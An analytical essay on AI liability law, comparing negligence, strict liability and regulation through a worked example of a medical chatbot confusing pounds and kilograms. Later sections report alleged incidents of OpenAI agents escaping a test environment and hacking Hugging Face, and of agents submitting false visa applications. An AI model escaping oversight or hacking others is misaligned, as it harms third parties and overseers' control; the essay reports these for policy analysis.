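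Suppose a provider corrects its hosted model everywhere after one month. With an open-weight model, it publishes the correction after one month, half of the developers install it at once, and the others take ten months longer on average. *T* is then six months instead of one. With equal use, the open model would have to make a sixth as many dangerous errors at release to do no more harm than the hosted one. If the hosted model needed about 3,000 faultless tests, as in the dosing example, the open one would need about 18,000.

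These numbers are invented, and some developers never install corrections. But the calculation supports a proposal, reported by Partnership on AI, to hold open models to "a higher bar" in testing because their makers can do less after release. By the same calculation, a provider could lower that bar by getting corrections to users faster.

The provider can also offer the model in hosted form first and release the weights later, but this trial period offers little protection without a good reporting system. In the earlier example, 20 medical advisers together produced two dangerous doses a month, so three months of hosted use would produce about six. If staff reported every case, the chance that the provider would hear of none before releasing the weights would be only 0.25%. If they reported one in ten, it would be about 55%.

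Deliberate misuse is more worrying than error because *T* may have no limit. Someone who wants help with a poisoning has no reason to install a safer version. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can remove a model's safety training fairly cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. Before releasing weights, a company should therefore test whether it can remove the safeguards itself. Partnership on AI describes such tests, and the Future of Life Institute bill would have courts consider whether the developer ran them. If the safeguards are easy to remove, the company should judge the model as if it had none.

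#### Inspection and repair by others

Supporters of open release reply that it lets many more people find and fix faults. A developer with the weights can retrain a model that mishandles units without waiting for the provider, and can keep using a version that the provider would have retired. An expert acting for an injured patient can rerun the original model without anyone's permission, so open models need no special archive as long as someone keeps a copy. Williams and colleagues add that a developer with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes a hosted model.

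This is a good reply for accidental faults if the developers are competent and share what they find. If one of the 20 developers corrects the unit error and publishes the correction, the other 19 can install it even if the provider has gone out of business. But the right to modify a model does not oblige anyone to improve it. If the developer that corrects the error doesn't publish the correction, each of the others has to find the same rare fault alone, and a small firm may not have the skill to repair it.

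The reply is much weaker for misuse, because outsiders can repair only the copies that people want repaired. A higher standard should therefore focus on dangerous abilities that remain after the safeguards are removed. For ordinary faults such as wrong doses, outside repair would be much more likely if the provider published its test cases with the weights, because every developer could then check its own version.

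## Negligence, strict liability or regulation

Testing an open model more thoroughly or correcting a hosted one faster costs money, so a provider needs a reason to do either. Negligence, strict liability and regulation can each give it one. Negligence and strict liability make the provider pay after someone is hurt, although a provider that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence. Regulation lets officials require the provider to monitor and correct the model before anyone is hurt.

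The choice between negligence, strict liability and regulation matters less when the evidence of a fault is clear. A provider that ignores a pharmacist's letter with three worked examples would be held responsible under any of them. A case with weak evidence is a better test. Suppose the provider of a hosted model receives three emails in two months. A hospital writes that its medical adviser gave "an odd dose for a child" but doesn't include the question that prompted it. The developer of a pharmacy chatbot mentions trouble with units in the last line of a message about billing. A patient complains that some app recommended far too many tablets. A different support worker closes each email. The model does confuse pounds with kilograms, and in the third month a child suffers liver damage from an overdose.

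### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the child's parents would have to show that a careful provider would have investigated. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose an investigation would have cost $40,000, emails this vague point to a real fault one time in ten, and the fault would go on to cause $3 million of injuries. The expected harm is $300,000, so the provider should have investigated. If such emails pointed to a real fault only one time in 100, the expected harm would be $30,000, and the provider could reasonably have closed them. The formula copes well with weak evidence in principle. In practice, a jury has to estimate the probability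 after learning that a child was injured, which probably makes the emails look more alarming than they did at the time.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He argues against replacing it with more specialised rules, as many legal scholars propose, because foundation models have too many uses for such rules to fit. Product liability, for example, generally requires someone to have sold or distributed the model commercially, so it would not cover harm from a model that was stolen or used only internally. Negligence applies in all of these cases. It also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who never pay the developer for them.

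Ramakrishnan qualifies this defence because negligence law has gaps. For example, it rarely requires care to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cover AI behaviour that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. Courts could also extend it to behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety. This gap doesn't affect the overdosed child, whose injury is physical, but it might affect a patient if a medical adviser wrongly told her she had cancer.

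The other gap concerns proof. The parents don't know about the three emails, which are in the provider's files. They could probably obtain them through the courts, but the cost might persuade them to settle for little or not sue at all. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". Under it, a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

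Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan gives extreme examples, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. A wrong dose is less clear-cut, since people know that language models make mistakes. The parents could argue that people legitimately expect software to distinguish pounds from kilograms. Ramakrishnan also suggests comparing a model's behaviour with what its developer intended, which would help the parents if the provider had promised correct unit conversions in a published specification. But that test might encourage providers to publish vaguer specifications.

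### The reward for not looking

If a provider is liable only for faults it knows about, it can save money by not finding out. Suppose correcting the unit error would cost $200,000. A provider that investigates the three emails can expect to spend $60,000, which is $40,000 for the investigation plus $20,000 for a one-in-ten chance of having to make the correction. The table compares this with the cost of ignoring the emails.

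| Rule | Expected cost of ignoring the emails | When investigating is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known faults | Nothing | Never |
| Negligence | $300,000 × the share of the harm that victims recover | If victims would recover more than 20% |
| Strict liability | The same, but victims recover more easily because they need not prove carelessness | If victims would recover more than 20% |
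| A regulatory duty to investigate | The fine × the chance of getting caught | If the expected fine is more than $60,000 |

Victims may well recover less than 20% of the harm, because many patients never learn that a dose was wrong and others don't sue. If victims recover 10%, ignoring the emails costs the provider $30,000, half as much as investigating them, even though an investigation would prevent $300,000 of expected harm.

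Investigating also creates evidence. Suppose the fault had already caused $500,000 of injuries before the emails arrived, and a file confirming the fault would raise the victims' recovery from 10% to 50% of their losses. That adds $20,000 to the expected cost of investigating. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The problem is especially serious for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

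Disclosure has a similar drawback. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect companies' lawyers to press for less openness because honest warnings help plaintiffs prove that a harm was foreseeable. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write. They also report the counterargument that companies may escape the worst liability because they warned people often and tried to protect them. This is plausible for a company that acted on its own warnings, since reasonable care is a defence to negligence, but a company that warned of a danger and did nothing about it is worse off than one that kept quiet.

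A company can be worse off for searching its own records. According to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Anthropic seems to have discovered its false visa applications only when it went back through its agents' logs. It would have had nothing to disclose if it had never searched them, and the disclosure brought it bad publicity and a White House order.

American evidence law removes some of the legal risk of correcting a fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an injury, such as a model update after the child's overdose, to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. But federal courts generally don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair, which is the step a cautious lawyer would most want to avoid.

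### Strict liability

Kahn's example of strict liability is a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes, however careful the owner was. If the same rule applied to the medical adviser, the parents would still have to prove that the model caused the overdose, but the three emails would be irrelevant. A provider that expects to pay whether or not it was careful has a reason to find its model's faults early. It would still have one reason not to look for them, because punitive damages depend on whether a company knew of the danger, as VandeHei and Allen note.

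Strict liability can also influence which uses a provider allows, because the provider pays even for injuries that occur despite reasonable care. Under negligence it pays nothing for those injuries, so it has little financial reason to ask whether it should sell its model for dosing at all. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents the issue as whether society or the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI should carry the risk.

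Strict product liability still requires proof of a defect. American law requires no such proof for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for applying this rule to advanced AI because the technology poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Porcaro cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

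The argument is much stronger for autonomous hacking than for medical advice. Courts usually ask whether an activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. A careful provider and developer can make dosing errors rare, and asking a chatbot about medicines is now very common. The parents would have a better chance with a product liability claim.

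#### What strict liability could cost

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability but warns that it might not work, could restrict open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability would fail to deter a provider if too few victims sue, as the table suggests. It is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so liability gives it no incentive to avoid the other $90 billion.

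Strict liability puts pressure on open models because a company that gives away its weights has no customers to pass the cost on to. It would be liable for copies it can't correct, while researchers, small firms and their patients received most of the benefit. It might stop releasing weights even if the benefits were greater than the harm. This is an example of Ramakrishnan's more general objection that strict liability may suppress useful models because developers would bear the costs without receiving all the benefits. Some pressure is justified, since faulty open copies stay in use for longer. But negligence, unlike strict liability, lets a court weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the harm.

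Strict liability might lead a provider to enter its customers' markets, because it would have to pay for their mistakes. Suppose a small software firm pays a provider $200,000 a year for access to a model and earns $5 million from a medical adviser built on it. If strict liability adds $300,000 to the provider's yearly costs, the provider loses money on this customer. It could raise its price or refuse medical customers. It could also build its own medical adviser, which would bring in the $5 million and give it control over the instructions and the guideline library. Patients might be safer if one company could trace and correct every fault, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

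Insurance could spread these costs if insurers were willing to sell it. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage organisations from deploying AI agents at all unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. A large model provider could bear more risk than most hospitals, but insurers would still find it hard to set a premium for a model whose uses nobody can list.

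### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states would put these cases under product liability. A "frontier" model would count as a product even if the provider hosts it and sells access as a service, which would settle the argument the defendants raised in *Garcia*. The model's developer would be its manufacturer. If one company trained the original model and another frontier developer contributed to a later version, both would be manufacturers.

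To count as a frontier model, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury or similar harm if it ran without meaningful human control. The general model behind a medical adviser might well qualify, but a model designed and used only to read X-rays would not. Developers could not argue in their defence that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Ramakrishnan notes that California has already abolished the autonomy defence.

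#### Sharing the cost

Everyone in the chain whose acts or omissions were a legal cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the parents could claim the full amount from the provider, the developer or the hospital. A court would then divide the cost among them. It would consider how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, how close each was to the harm, and what information each had about the model's behaviour. The provider's share should rise because it had received all three emails and the developer none.

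Contracts often divide the cost differently. According to the bill's findings, developers of frontier models routinely use contracts to shift liability to firms that have limited ability to test the model or avoid the harm. Suppose the parents win $1 million from the provider, but the medical adviser's developer has agreed to indemnify (reimburse) the provider for such claims. If the developer can pay, it bears the whole $1 million even though it never saw the emails, and the provider loses nothing for having closed them.

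The bill would void these indemnities, along with terms of service that waive or limit claims under it. This is a valuable change, because liability can't make a provider more careful if the provider can pass the entire cost to its customers. The usual argument for indemnities is that a customer should pay for the risks it controls, and the bill already allows for this. If a developer strips out the model's safety warnings, for example, a provider that has paid the parents can recover the developer's fair share. The companies would lose some certainty because a court would decide the shares after the injury.

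#### Monitoring and updates as signs of a defect

Under section 7 of the bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective would apply the state's existing product law and also consider a list of factors. Several concern what the company did after release:

- monitoring usage, including by customers who reach the model through a programming interface
- monitoring how the model behaves in use
- providing channels for reports of harm or near-harm
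- having processes for "timely investigation, mitigation, model update, or withdrawal"

The three emails fit this list closely. The provider had a channel for reports but no working process for investigating them. The parents could use that as evidence that the model was defective.

None of these factors is a duty in itself. If the provider closed the emails and nobody was injured, nobody could sue for damages under the bill, and the bill gives no official the power to reopen them. A court could also find the model reasonably safe despite poor monitoring, because the bill doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries. It also doesn't specify how many staff a provider needs to read its reports.

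Ramakrishnan criticises product liability for focusing on finished products and neglecting procedures. The bill partly addresses this by treating bad procedures as a sign of a bad product. Judging a product by its maker's procedures is a little odd, but it makes more sense for a hosted model, which the provider keeps supplying and can keep changing, than for a model whose weights the provider published two years ago.

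The bill also gives developers less reason to avoid investigating risks. A model may be defective if its developer "knew or should have known" of a risk and failed to give adequate warning. Developers would have to keep records, including incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour, for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could draw the conclusion least favourable to it. A provider that had deleted the emails, or had no record of considering them, might then do worse than one that investigated and made an honest mistake.

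Keeping logs for six years would again conflict with customers' demands that providers retain no data. The bill requires records "sufficient to establish" what the developer did, and it should specify that these records need not include whole conversations.

### A duty to investigate

A regulator could require the provider to investigate weak reports whether or not anyone sues. A rule might require the provider to log every report of possible physical harm, have a qualified person assess it within a week, compare it with similar reports, and record why it closed the case. In the example, someone reading the three emails together would have noticed that two were about excessive or unusual doses and the third about units. They could probably have found the fault in an afternoon with a few dozen test questions.

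Inspectors could check a sample of closed reports. If they had a one-in-four chance of finding the neglected emails and the fine was $300,000, ignoring the emails would cost the provider an expected $75,000, more than the $60,000 for investigating. The expected fine doesn't depend on how many patients discover that a dose was wrong. Inspectors might also find the emails before the child's overdose, while a lawsuit could only come after it.

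Companies can comply on paper with a duty to investigate reports by closing each one with the same paragraph. A regulator could test for this by submitting realistic reports of a fault it already knows about and checking whether the provider reproduces the fault. Like the duty to update, this duty would avoid most of the privacy problems of content review, but it would miss faults that nobody reports.

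Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts making sure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Ramakrishnan would also keep tort law. A few companies have most of the technical expertise, so a regulator may lack the skill to question them, or may come to share their point of view. An injured child also needs compensation, which a fine paid to the government doesn't provide.

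Liability and regulation can work together. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by Matthew Scherer under which strict liability would ordinarily apply to AI that a special agency had not certified as safe. A similar rule could apply after release. A provider whose system for handling reports passed regular inspections would be liable only for negligence, and any other provider would face strict liability. Investigating reports would then reduce a provider's legal risk, but the inspections would have to be rigorous enough to justify the more lenient standard.

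### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

In September 2026, American senators were negotiating a bill based mainly on regulation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the commerce secretary might gain the power to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could defeat the Future of Life Institute's plan to have states pass the institute's own bill.

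Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has pushed hardest for liability. At a hearing on 30 September he called for new AI rules. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), but it would not cover the child's overdose.

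Two other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

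Some supporters of liability use it to argue against regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, objects to this, citing an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that the technology investor David Sacks shared online. Marcus agrees with Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but argues that liability is pointless without the right regulation. "Pointless" goes too far, because negligence law already applies and can compensate victims. But Marcus is right that supporting either liability or regulation is no reason to reject the other, and the three emails show why a provider may need both.

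After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this, citing Politico. Like Hawley's bill, the proposal focuses on hacking, so it would leave out ordinary faults in customers' applications unless the final rule covered every harm that such a model causes.

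#### The European Parliament

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault rather than strict liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

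On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about the withdrawal. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, though parts of it are not yet in force.

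Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer is liable. The new Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like the charger when it causes physical injuries. A new act would make more difference for harms the directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination, and for accidents during testing. Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation for injured people, which the AI Act doesn't provide.

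### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate human compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. The states are suing under their consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about these risks.

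The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The company replies that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Florida had filed a similar case in June, accusing OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

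The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, concerns OpenAI's research. It alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from the test environment. It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. This is the current case most similar to the three unread emails.

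California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. California wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

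The main allegations in these cases concern OpenAI's own models and products, not applications built by other firms. California's are about experimental models from which OpenAI deliberately left out the safeguards it puts in released ones, and the eight states are suing over ChatGPT. The eight states' complaint about medical advice could affect other applications indirectly. If a court ordered OpenAI to correct that advice and the company retrained the underlying model, a hospital's medical adviser built on that model might inherit the correction, but it would not if OpenAI only changed ChatGPT's instructions or filters.

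The legal arguments would also be hard to reuse against a provider whose model runs inside another firm's application. The consumer protection claims depend largely on what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT, but patients who use a hospital's AI medical adviser may never have read anything from the company that trained the model.
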